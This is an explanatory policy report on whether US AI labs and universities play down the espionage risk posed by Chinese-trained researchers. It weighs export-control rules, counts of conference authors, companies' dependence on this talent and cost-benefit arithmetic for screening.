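# Why AI Labs and Universities Resist Screening Chinese Researchers, and How Large the Spying Risk Is

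## What is the dispute over screening foreign AI researchers about?

American companies and universities develop much of the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and they recruit researchers from many countries. China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security. China is also the United States' chief rival in AI, so some of the researchers American labs most want to hire are citizens of the country with the most to gain from the labs' secrets. Some officials and executives want to check these researchers more closely or keep them away from the most sensitive work. Companies and universities have mostly opposed limits based on nationality. Their critics suspect self-interest, because an institution that depends on Chinese researchers has a reason to believe that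 few of them steal.

The dispute flared up again in October 2026, when the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI in a case with no Chinese suspect. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (Department of Justice, 2026) describes the charge as using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. No court has tested the allegation. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan et al., 2026) reports that the engineer had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta, lived in the United States for more than a decade and become a permanent resident. Several of the screening measures under discussion would not have applied to this engineer.

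### What an insider could take

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access steals or leaks secrets, willingly or under pressure. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, sorts an AI company's secrets into four kinds. (Helen Toner leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.)

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file containing them has the model, without the research team, months of work, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. A leading model's file is probably several terabytes, and Toner calls smuggling it out "non-trivial but possible". Training data includes trillions of words of text, examples written by experts, and people's ratings of rival answers. Chip designs matter too, though a thief can do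 little with them without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to one Taiwanese company. Much of what the engineer Linwei Ding took from Google concerned chips. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Then there are algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how about designing and training models. They include a model's architecture, the order of its training steps, practical tricks and untried ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study, that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. A stolen model can be used at once, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and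 engineers to apply it. China has plenty of engineers, but American export controls restrict its access to the best chips, so a method that saves computing power ought to be especially useful there.

Know-how of this sort is also the hardest thing to guard. Many employees may need it to do their jobs, and it exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An important idea may take only a few sentences to explain, so one person can remember it. Experts at RAND's workshop pointed out that something like the attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

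The difficulty is most acute when researchers change jobs. If an employee copies files, the company can find traces on its systems and ask for the files back. It can do neither if the employee simply remembers how the last training run worked. The new employer is also usually paying for expertise that is hard to separate from this knowledge. Toner told the senators that algorithmic secrets frequently travel between companies, and between countries, in the heads of researchers who change employers. Much of that movement has nothing to do with China. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes recent disputes in which AI companies accuse departing staff of taking secrets in their last days at work, hiding the copying and going straight to a competitor. Those disputes involve copied files, and lawyers have far less evidence to work with when a departing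 employee copied nothing.

Sources disagree about how much of the spying risk comes from insiders. Tromblay (2025) calls them the most damaging channel of Chinese economic espionage. The twenty experts RAND consulted rated human routes, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible even for the least capable class of attacker, though they were judging what attackers could do rather than counting past cases. But Toner's own examples include two thefts by hackers. One hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took algorithmic secrets, and others seized four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data, in April 2026. Nothing in her account suggests that checks on staff would have stopped either theft. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation, which requires only customer accounts.

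### Vetting, monitoring, nationality limits and visas

Public debate tends to put four different measures under the one word "screening", and people who favour one of them often oppose another.

Personnel vetting means checking an individual's background, contacts, finances and conduct, before and during access to sensitive material. Just Security cites American arms-export rules under which nationality alone does not bar a foreign employee from controlled information. In certain cases the employer may instead check for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business or financial ties. Two Chinese citizens on the same team could therefore get different results. For the most sensitive posts, the article recommends using the government's guidelines for security clearances, which also cover factors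 like financial vulnerability that can disqualify an American-born employee.

A nationality-based restriction limits hiring, entry or access for everyone of a given citizenship, regardless of their individual records. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which temporarily barred foreigners of every nationality from using two of Anthropic's models, was an extreme case. Vetting is different in principle but can have the same effect in practice. Almost anyone who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, such as their parents, so an employer that treats this contact as disqualifying is in effect restricting by nationality.

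Employers can monitor access to secrets without considering nationality. They record who opens which file and restrict each secret to the staff who need it. Just Security adds that AI companies should log staff prompts to internal models and the responses, since a powerful model can produce sensitive information that wasn't stored anywhere. These measures work well against copying but poorly against staff sharing secrets in conversation.

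A U.S. consular officer decides whether to grant a visa before the applicant reaches an American laboratory, and the employer does not control the outcome. A refusal may be based on the applicant's own record or on a rule about a whole category of applicants, so it can resemble either vetting or a nationality limit. It keeps the applicant out of harmless work as well as sensitive work, and it does not affect anyone already in the country.

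### Whom the deemed-export rule reaches

One rule based on citizenship has applied in American workplaces for decades. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. Release includes showing or explaining the technology. If an engineer in California explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to China by the company.

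The employer needs a licence only where a shipment to that country would need one. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) require a separate application for each person, with a full résumé and the employer's written plan for controlling access. If the employer accepts the conditions, the stated policy is to approve the application unless there is an unacceptable risk that the technology will end up with the wrong users. The rule does not regulate hiring. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which predate 2013, justify the rule on the ground that no way of passing on sensitive know-how is more effective than working side by side.

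"Foreign person" here excludes American citizens, permanent residents, and people with protected status, such as refugees and people granted asylum.

| Group | Does the deemed-export rule apply? | What else could affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens on visas | Yes | Vetting, monitoring, nationality limits, visa refusals |
| Chinese citizens with permanent residence | No | Vetting, monitoring, and nationality limits that go by citizenship |
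| Naturalised Americans born in China | No | Vetting and monitoring |
| Other Americans of Chinese descent | No | Vetting and monitoring |

The Commerce Department's deemed-export rule counts only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer from Beijing who has become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Arms-export law is stricter and counts every country whose citizenship the person has ever held, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers. The deemed-export rule did not cover the Saudi engineer at OpenAI, who had a green card, and it does not cover a Chinese colleague who has one, however sensitive the work.

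The rule has two further gaps. First, the regulations exempt fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. This exempts much of university science. Second, the rule covers only controlled technology, and a training method is not controlled merely because it is valuable. In January 2025 the government extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But that May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the regulation's new requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Access to the two Anthropic models was under no export control before the June 2026 order, according to a Just Security article on that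 order. Most employees of AI companies will never need to handle controlled information, according to the journal's article on vetting. The existing rule is therefore poorly suited to protecting the secrets that are hardest to guard.

### Discounting a risk, denying it and accepting it

It is hard to find a large AI company that denies the risk of espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports on how OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to counter foreign spies. But a company can take such steps and still discount the risk, meaning that it rates the risk lower than the evidence warrants.

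Knowingly accepting a risk is different from discounting it, which means believing it is smaller than the evidence supports. Suppose a research team is worth $50 million a year to a company, and the evidence supports a 2 per cent yearly chance that someone on it leaks a secret worth $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a company that knows this and keeps the team has sensibly accepted the risk. Now suppose the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance, with an expected loss of $100 million a year, but the managers keep the team because they believe the chance is 1 per cent. They are discounting the risk. An outsider can distinguish the two cases only by knowing what the managers believed and what the evidence supported, both of which are hard to find out.

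A company could choose to accept some risk that its know-how will be stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for know-how, the upper ones involving isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They observe that a company might reasonably protect its model weights to the fourth level and its know-how only to the second, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

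A company can estimate the risk correctly and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else. If the leak in the first example would also cost the country $4 billion that the company never has to pay, the total expected loss is $100 million a year, twice what the team is worth to its employer. Unless the public also gains from the team's work, the company is taking a risk that the public would refuse. This may well be a more serious complaint against the AI companies than discounting, and better information about spies would not fix it.

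In The Washington Times (2024), Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that examined AI safety in coordination with the State Department, relayed an insider's account of a laboratory official who was not worried about theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. The story is third-hand, so it proves little about the industry, but the official's reason for discounting the risk is plainly weak. A thief can use a stolen model in private, and a stolen training method may produce a model that looks nothing like the original. It is just as possible to overstate the risk. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay urging far tighter security, calls the Google theft "probably just the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but one arrest is not enough to show how much theft goes undetected.

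### What a motive can show

If a company with many Chinese researchers says that insider theft is rare, the fact that it benefits from that answer is a good reason to check the claim. But the benefit is not evidence that the claim is false, since it doesn't affect how often employees steal.

A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener starts at even odds on whether theft is rare, and a company with a motive to say so would say it 95 times in 100 if it were true and 90 times in 100 if it were false. Hearing the statement should move the listener from 50 per cent to about 51. The motive makes the company's statement almost useless as evidence, but it doesn't push the listener below 50 per cent, so a critic would be wrong to conclude from the motive that theft must be common. The motive also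 doesn't weaken arguments and records that others can examine for themselves, and an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than usual.

People who warn about spying may be right, but their claims call for the same caution because they also have interests at stake. In Constantin's article, the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about such threats, says big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries are. Security agencies have budgets to defend, and politicians gain from looking tough on China.

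AI companies want to hire freely, but a rival that steals their methods takes away a lead they have spent billions on, so they won't necessarily be complacent about spying. A university that publishes most of its research has less to lose from theft, so its interest in playing down the risk may be less conflicted.

The charge against these institutions has two parts. The first is that their dependence on researchers from China gives them a motive to play down the risk of espionage. Whether it does depends on how much they rely on these researchers and what they would lose by screening them. The second is that they do play down the risk, so that their statements and precautions reflect a lower estimate of it than the evidence supports.

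## How much do American labs and universities depend on researchers from China?

Somewhat more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China, about as many as earned it in the United States. This estimate comes mostly from studies of who writes papers for one conference. Such studies are a fair guide to published research but a much weaker one to the closed teams at AI companies, which hold most of the secrets worth stealing.

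### Counting conference authors

NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) is the largest and most prestigious annual AI conference. In 2020 the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, began using it to track AI talent through its think tank, MacroPolo. MacroPolo sampled authors from the 2019 conference, looked up each one's first degree, graduate school and current employer, and treated the country of the first degree as the researcher's country of origin. NeurIPS accepted 21.6 per cent of the papers submitted that year, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), so MacroPolo took the authors to represent roughly the top fifth of the field.

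A first degree is only a rough guide to where a researcher comes from, and it doesn't show citizenship. By this measure, a student from Shanghai who went to college in California counts as American. An engineer who graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese even after becoming a US citizen, although the deemed-export rule no longer applies to that engineer. The share of researchers who trained in China may therefore be much larger than the share that a limit on Chinese citizens would exclude. *Voices of Innovation*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET, found that about 74 per cent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes said they planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship.

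MacroPolo (2020) classed an institution as American if its headquarters were in the United States, so its count could include someone in an American company's Beijing office. It also included current graduate students, and counted a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same as the head of a laboratory.

The more serious gap in the data is unpublished company work. Companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of the top 100 from 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Over the same period, they released a growing share of the notable models. Nobody can tell from conference papers whether the teams that publish little have more or fewer China-trained members than the rest of the field.

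The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes the Paulson Institute as promoting constructive ties between the United States and China, so the Institute may welcome numbers that show how much America gains from Chinese researchers. That motive matters little here because others can repeat the count. The Economist did so in 2026 for a later conference and got broadly similar results.

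### From a quarter to more than a third

The 2019 sample contained 675 authors, of whom 59 per cent worked at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, report where the authors at US institutions had taken their first degrees: 31 per cent in the United States, 27 per cent in China, and 11 per cent each in Europe and India. (Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, was also one of the original study's authors.)

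The China-trained share at American institutions had risen to 38 per cent by 2022, just ahead of the American-trained share at 37 per cent, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The share from all other countries fell from 42 per cent in 2019 to 25 per cent in 2022.

For its 2025 count, The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Roughly 35 per cent of the authors at American institutions had a Chinese undergraduate degree, and as many had an American one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continues the tracker that MacroPolo ran before it closed in 2025. Its count for 2025 covered 10,280 authors, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Carnegie found that the China-trained share at American institutions had risen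 by 4 percentage points since 2022.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025, The Economist | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: trained in China | 29% | 47% | 51% | 57% |
| Authors at US institutions: trained in China | 27% | 38% | 35% | Up 4 points since 2022 |
| Authors at US institutions: trained in the US | 31% | 37% | 35% | About 34% |
| China-trained authors: working in China | 37% | 57–58% | 68% | 69% |

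(The figure of 34 per cent is a calculation. American-trained researchers were 13 per cent of Carnegie's authors, 89 per cent of them worked in the United States, and 34 per cent of all authors worked there.)

So the share at American institutions has either fallen or risen slightly since 2022. The Economist's sample included perhaps 1,300 authors at American institutions, which gives a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because co-authors often have similar backgrounds, so a fall from 38 to 35 per cent could easily be chance.

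Carnegie's sample is much larger, but it isn't random. It consists of authors with full career histories, which researchers report themselves on the website that handles NeurIPS submissions (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). If researchers from some countries fill in their histories more fully than others, the shares will be skewed. Adding Carnegie's 4 points to the earlier 38 per cent to get 42 would also be unreliable, because Carnegie and Sheehan and Zhuang give different figures for where researchers worked in 2022. The rise since 2019 is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the direction since 2022 is unclear.

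The Chinese share is lower among the most senior researchers. CSET's analysts listed the 100 US-based researchers with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. The lists overlapped, leaving 217 people. About 70 per cent of them were born abroad or had taken a degree abroad, a figure sometimes cited in debates about Chinese talent, but only 50, or 23 per cent, came from China. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired by 2022, so the list largely reflects who came to America decades ago.

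A similar pattern appears among the most elite 2 per cent of conference authors, though this group covers the whole world rather than American institutions. Brookings reports MacroPolo's finding that the share who had trained in China rose from 10 per cent in 2019 to 26 per cent in 2022, still well below China's 47 per cent of the wider group that year.

### Most of those already in America have stayed

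Of the 675 authors in the 2019 sample, 100 had trained in China and were doing research at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of those at companies worked for one of seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

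A sample of 100 is large enough to support the main finding. If it were a random sample of China-trained researchers of similar standing in America, the true share who stayed would probably be between 79 and 92 per cent, and the share who went to China between about 5 and 17 per cent. Even at the low end, roughly four in five stayed through six years of pandemic travel bans, visa trouble and federal prosecutions of Chinese scientists. On average, a little over 2 per cent of the sample left each year.

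The sample is too small to support much finer conclusions. Sheehan and Zhuang observe that the ten who went to China tended to be very influential, among them Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot. That may be a real pattern, but it would change if two or three researchers had had different careers. A headcount is also a poor measure of what America lost, since one founder of a leading Chinese company may matter more than several of the researchers who stayed.

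By 2019, the 100 had also already come to America, found a place there and published at a top conference, before relations got much worse. The record of the 87 is therefore weak evidence about whether someone deciding today would apply for a doctorate in Pittsburgh or in Beijing.

The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers credited on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's seven main papers and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned home. This doesn't contradict the high rate of staying, because the study covered only people who had worked for a Chinese company, a group that includes many returnees and few people who stayed in the United States. The study shows that DeepSeek benefited from some American training, but it can't show how often people with such training leave.

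### Fewer are arriving

A much smaller share of China-trained researchers now seems to come to the United States. In 2019, 56 per cent of the China-trained authors at NeurIPS worked or studied at US institutions. By 2025 the share had dropped to about 22 per cent, judging by The Economist's figures: American organisations employed 32 per cent of all authors, 35 per cent of those had trained in China, and China had trained 51 per cent of all authors.

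The Chinese share at American institutions held up anyway because China now produces so many more researchers. NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. The number of China-trained authors at American institutions has therefore probably more than doubled, even though a Chinese graduate is now far less likely to end up at one.

The Carnegie Endowment attributes the change to China's booming AI industry and to tighter US visa rules, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the study, told reporters that pay at Chinese AI companies is now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, according to The News International. More researchers are also returning to China after studying abroad: The Economist found that 12 per cent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2019, and 28 per cent by 2025. Most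 of those who take graduate degrees in America still stay to work.

Carnegie's count of conference authors may not yet show the effects of recent visa restrictions and funding cuts, because many of those researchers decided to study or work in America years ago, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out. Stanford HAI measures arrivals more directly. It reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone, which means that the number was still at about 55 per cent of its 2017 level a year earlier. Such a large one-year fall needs another year's data before anyone relies on it. The figures also cover all nationalities, so they don't show how many fewer people came from China. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according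 to Fortune (2026).

MacroPolo found in 2020 that most international researchers at American institutions had first come for graduate school, and that the largest group came from China. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. AI companies therefore depend on student visas even if they have never sponsored one. Turning away doctoral applicants in 2026 may leave companies with fewer researchers to hire in 2031.

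Foreign students earn about half of American doctorates in AI-relevant fields. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that nearly half of graduates with these doctorates were not US citizens. A briefing by NSPC Batten (2026), a policy centre at the University of Virginia, puts international students' share over the last decade at nearly 60 per cent. Both figures cover all foreign nationalities, so they give only an upper limit on the Chinese share. Universities also depend on these students to do much of the research in their laboratories, apart from any tuition they pay.

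The same briefing repeats a claim, also found elsewhere, that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers go on to work at American institutions. The number appears on a website titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker* and billed as version 3.0 of MacroPolo's project. The site gives 11 per cent as the share of top China-educated researchers who remain in China, while Carnegie's edition, which Ma and Binyi Yang produced with MacroPolo's method, gives 69 per cent. The site also gives 59 per cent as the current share of elite researchers at US institutions, but that is the real tracker's figure for 2019. The site's numbers are too unreliable to use, and they greatly exaggerate how many Chinese researchers choose America.

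### Inside the companies

Evidence about individual AI companies is thin and mixed. Meta named 11 researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory in June 2025. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star. Half of the laboratory's staff were from China, according to a leaked list reported by The Economist. These shares are high, but they come from one small group that Meta hand-picked to compete at the front of the field.

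The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and found that 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, less than half the share among conference authors at American institutions. However, the list included marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers. If only half of the 483 were researchers, and everyone with a Chinese degree was among them, the share among researchers would be 30 per cent. The count also misses people who grew up in China and took all their degrees abroad.

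The two companies may simply differ. Meta was hiring established stars in a hurry, while OpenAI had built up its staff over a decade. Neither number, nor the conference average, can be assumed to hold for AI companies in general. Managers have a much stronger reason to hope that the spying risk is small when Chinese-born researchers make up half of their company's core team than when the share is a tenth. A critic who accuses a particular company of self-interest should therefore know something about its staff.

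### Could other researchers replace them?

Relying on a group of researchers matters less if employers can easily replace them. The conference figures allow a rough test of the extreme case, in which American institutions lose every China-trained researcher at once.

On Carnegie's figures, 34 of every 100 authors at the 2025 conference work in the United States. About 12 of the 34 trained there, perhaps 13 trained in China, and the other 9 or so trained elsewhere. Bringing back American-trained researchers would barely help replace the 13 from China, because only one or two of the 100 trained in the United States and work abroad. Around 30 of the 100 trained in neither country, and about 21 of these work outside the United States. To fill the 13 posts from this group, American employers would have to attract roughly three in every five of them. That won't happen, because South Korea keeps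 77 per cent of its own researchers and Europe keeps 60 per cent, and both would presumably try hard to keep them.

This calculation leaves out people who have never published at NeurIPS, so it overstates how few replacements are available. Employers could promote some of these people, who would do nearly as well, and American universities could train more, though a doctorate takes years. But the calculation also treats all authors as interchangeable, which hides how hard some of them are to replace. A researcher who has spent three years finding out why large training runs fail knows things that few outsiders know, and a company can't quickly replace that person with a good graduate student.

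A Chinese researcher whom the United States turns away can probably find a good job in Beijing. The think tank ITIF (2025) calls the competition for AI talent largely zero-sum, since every Chinese-born researcher the United States attracts is one fewer for China. Losing researchers to China was less of a worry when those who returned had little chance of doing frontier work there. But now, according to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1, the model that startled American companies in January 2025, holds a degree from outside China.

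When a capable researcher leaves an American team for China, the team probably loses more than Chinese laboratories gain, because China already trains more than half of the world's NeurIPS authors and keeps most of them. A mass exclusion of Chinese researchers would therefore hurt the United States even if China gained little from it.

Most screening proposals would remove far fewer people than a ban on everyone who trained in China. If China-trained researchers make up 35 to 42 per cent of the leading researchers at American institutions, and vetting turned away one in twenty of them, those institutions would lose about 2 per cent of their leading researchers. Most could probably absorb that, unless the losses were concentrated in a few critical teams. A ban on everyone who trained in China would remove more than a third. A ban on Chinese citizens would remove somewhat fewer, depending on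 how many have naturalised. Dependence on these researchers therefore gives companies and universities a strong reason to oppose limits based on nationality, but a much weaker reason to oppose checks on individuals, unless the checks also deter many people who would have passed them.

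## What do AI companies lose if foreign researchers are screened out, and how have they resisted?

AI companies say that limits on foreign staff would damage their business. Anthropic said so in the October 2026 filing for its first public sale of shares, a document over which investors could sue it. The company called talent one of its most important advantages and warned that changes in immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified people, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). Lawyers list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning doesn't show how much damage the company expects.

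### What a restriction costs a company

A company that turns away a researcher loses the difference between what that person would have produced and what the best candidate it may still hire will produce. This gap is probably small for ordinary engineering jobs but may be very large for a few research roles. After the US government refused a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the country for 12 years, a fellow scientist called Chen "essential" to GPT-4.5, according to Aaj English TV's *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist*. Colleagues tend to be generous in such statements, but OpenAI also spends money on the problem. It advertised for a senior manager to run its programmes for hiring and keeping staff from around the world in *Head of Global Mobility and Immigration* (2026).

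Visa fees are a minor part of what AI companies stand to lose, at least for the largest ones. In September 2025 the Trump administration introduced a $100,000 fee on certain petitions for H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreigners temporarily for specialised jobs. Court orders have blocked that fee, but the administration has proposed a separate one of $103,265. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) cites government data showing 219 approved H-1B beneficiaries at Anthropic between the fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Paying the proposed fee for all of them would have cost Anthropic about $22.6 million over six years, compared with revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

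TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta, nevertheless urged the government in September 2026 to withdraw the proposed fee. Its members employ many ordinary engineers, so its letter is weak evidence of how AI companies would react to closer checks on the people who know their training methods.

Delay is a bigger worry. Where the deemed-export rule requires a licence, the employer must keep the foreign employee away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some exceptions exempt citizens of partner countries, but Just Security points out that no comparable exception exists for Chinese citizens. To use invented figures, if a researcher contributes $5 million a year and can do nothing else useful during a three-month wait for a licence, the delay costs the company $1.25 million. The researcher would probably do other work, which would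 make the cost lower, unless the project finished before the licence arrived.

Arms-export law is stricter for Chinese citizens, because the government's policy is to deny them licences. A company can't always predict whether an unreleased model will produce information this law covers. Just Security therefore expects companies to exclude some employees from jobs such as testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

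Restricted employees may also leave, and where they go depends on which companies the rule covers. If only one company limits its foreign staff, they can move across San Francisco to a competitor that doesn't. The risk of theft moves with them, so the company loses researchers without making the country safer. A company might therefore reasonably refuse to adopt a rule alone that it would accept for the whole industry. An industry-wide rule removes the advantage of moving to an American competitor, but it also makes jobs abroad more attractive.

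Restrictions also make work harder for those who stay. If four people on a team of ten may not know certain things, 24 of the 45 possible pairs consist of one person with access and one without, so more than half of the possible one-to-one conversations need care. This division would be harder to maintain at an AI company than at an aircraft factory, because the controlled item may be part of the tools that everyone uses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a company can make a deemed export if its systems automatically send a foreign employee's requests to a controlled model. An engineer who asks an internal coding assistant to fix an error might not know which model answered.

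### Why the company's sums can differ from society's

A company weighs these losses against the harm it expects to suffer from theft, and leaves out the harm to everyone else. The following example uses invented figures, and nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose a researcher is worth $5 million a year more to an American company, after pay, than the best available replacement. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the researcher steals or leaks a vital secret, which would cost American society $10 billion. The company would bear $2 billion of that, so its expected loss is $2 million a year. This is less than the $5 million it gains, so it keeps the researcher.

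Society's expected loss is $10 million a year, twice what the researcher is worth, but the company counts only the fifth of that loss that it would pay itself. If nothing else matters, excluding the researcher leaves society $5 million a year better off, which gives the government a good argument for a restriction.

But the government's calculation also omits what the researcher does next. Suppose the researcher joins a Chinese lab, and this costs American society $8 million a year. Exclusion then costs $13 million, counting the $5 million in lost work. That is more than the $10 million expected loss from theft, so society should want the researcher to stay, as the company does, though the company's reasons had nothing to do with society's interests.

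| Who is counting, and what happens after exclusion | Yearly cost of keeping the researcher | Yearly cost of excluding the researcher | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $2 million | $5 million | Keep |
| Society, if the researcher does not help China | $10 million | $5 million | Exclude |
| Society, if the researcher joins a Chinese lab | $10 million | $13 million | Keep |
| Society, if there is an even chance of a Chinese lab | $10 million | $9 million | Exclude |

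Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. If the researcher is as likely to go to Toronto as to Beijing, the expected harm falls to $4 million, and exclusion becomes cheaper again. If the researcher would certainly go to Beijing but the chance of theft is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000, society's expected loss from theft rises to $20 million, and exclusion is also cheaper. No security officer can tell an employee with a 1 in 500 chance of stealing from one with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The evidence is therefore far too weak for this kind of arithmetic to show whether a whole nationality should stay or go.

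A company can also be too strict. Suppose a theft would ruin the company but do no further damage, so that the company bears the whole $10 billion loss. Its expected loss is then $10 million a year, so it dismisses a researcher worth $5 million. If the researcher then does $8 million of harm at a Chinese lab, society would have been better off had the company kept the researcher. Heavy fines for leaks could also make companies too strict, since a manager who faces punishment for a theft but not for losing a researcher will tend to be overcautious.

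The model's result is steadier for measures that reduce theft without removing anyone. If closer monitoring halves the chance of theft and costs $1.5 million a year per researcher, it isn't worth the money to the company, whose expected loss falls by $1 million, but it is well worth it to society, whose expected loss falls by $5 million. This holds whether or not the researcher would otherwise have gone to China, though it assumes that monitoring doesn't drive good people away. Companies may therefore be right to resist excluding researchers and still spend too little on guarding their secrets.

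### How the companies argued in 2026

OpenAI publicly defended hiring foreign staff before the government acted. At an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026, Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of the company's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and asked for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for them, Dwoskin and colleagues report. Mulligan estimated that a significant number of OpenAI's employees were not American citizens and said they included Chinese nationals, according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which reproduces parts of the same article.

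Faster citizenship would solve a legal problem for OpenAI, because the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to naturalised employees. It would do much less to prevent spying, because if Chinese officials can pressure an engineer through parents in Shanghai, they can still do so after the engineer becomes a citizen. A quick, secure route to citizenship might make some immigrants less inclined to go home, which would help keep secrets in the country, but overall the proposal would help recruitment more than security.

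Others besides Mulligan also linked immigration to the contest with China. Fortune reports that several speakers at the Hill and Valley Forum, a Washington conference for technology executives and politicians, said the United States needed to attract the best people from around the world.

In private, companies fought a much more drastic idea. Trump administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from accessing the most advanced models. Industry pushback kept the ban out of the president's June executive order on AI, according to Just Security, which relies on reporting by the technology publication The Information. If the account is accurate, this is the clearest case of the companies' resistance changing policy, though officials may have had their own reasons for dropping the idea.

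The executive order instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show powerful models to the government before release. It also declared that the government was not creating a licensing regime for AI models, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). A separate presidential memorandum, issued about a week before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, offered AI companies help vetting their staff.

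On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In a statement quoted by DW, the company said that the order extended to "foreign national Anthropic employees". Some of these employees had helped build the models.

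It is unclear how many employees the order covered. Fortune (2026) describes it as covering all of Anthropic's non-citizen staff, but Just Security uses the legal term "foreign persons", which excludes green-card holders. That group could be much smaller at a company where many immigrants have been in the country for years.

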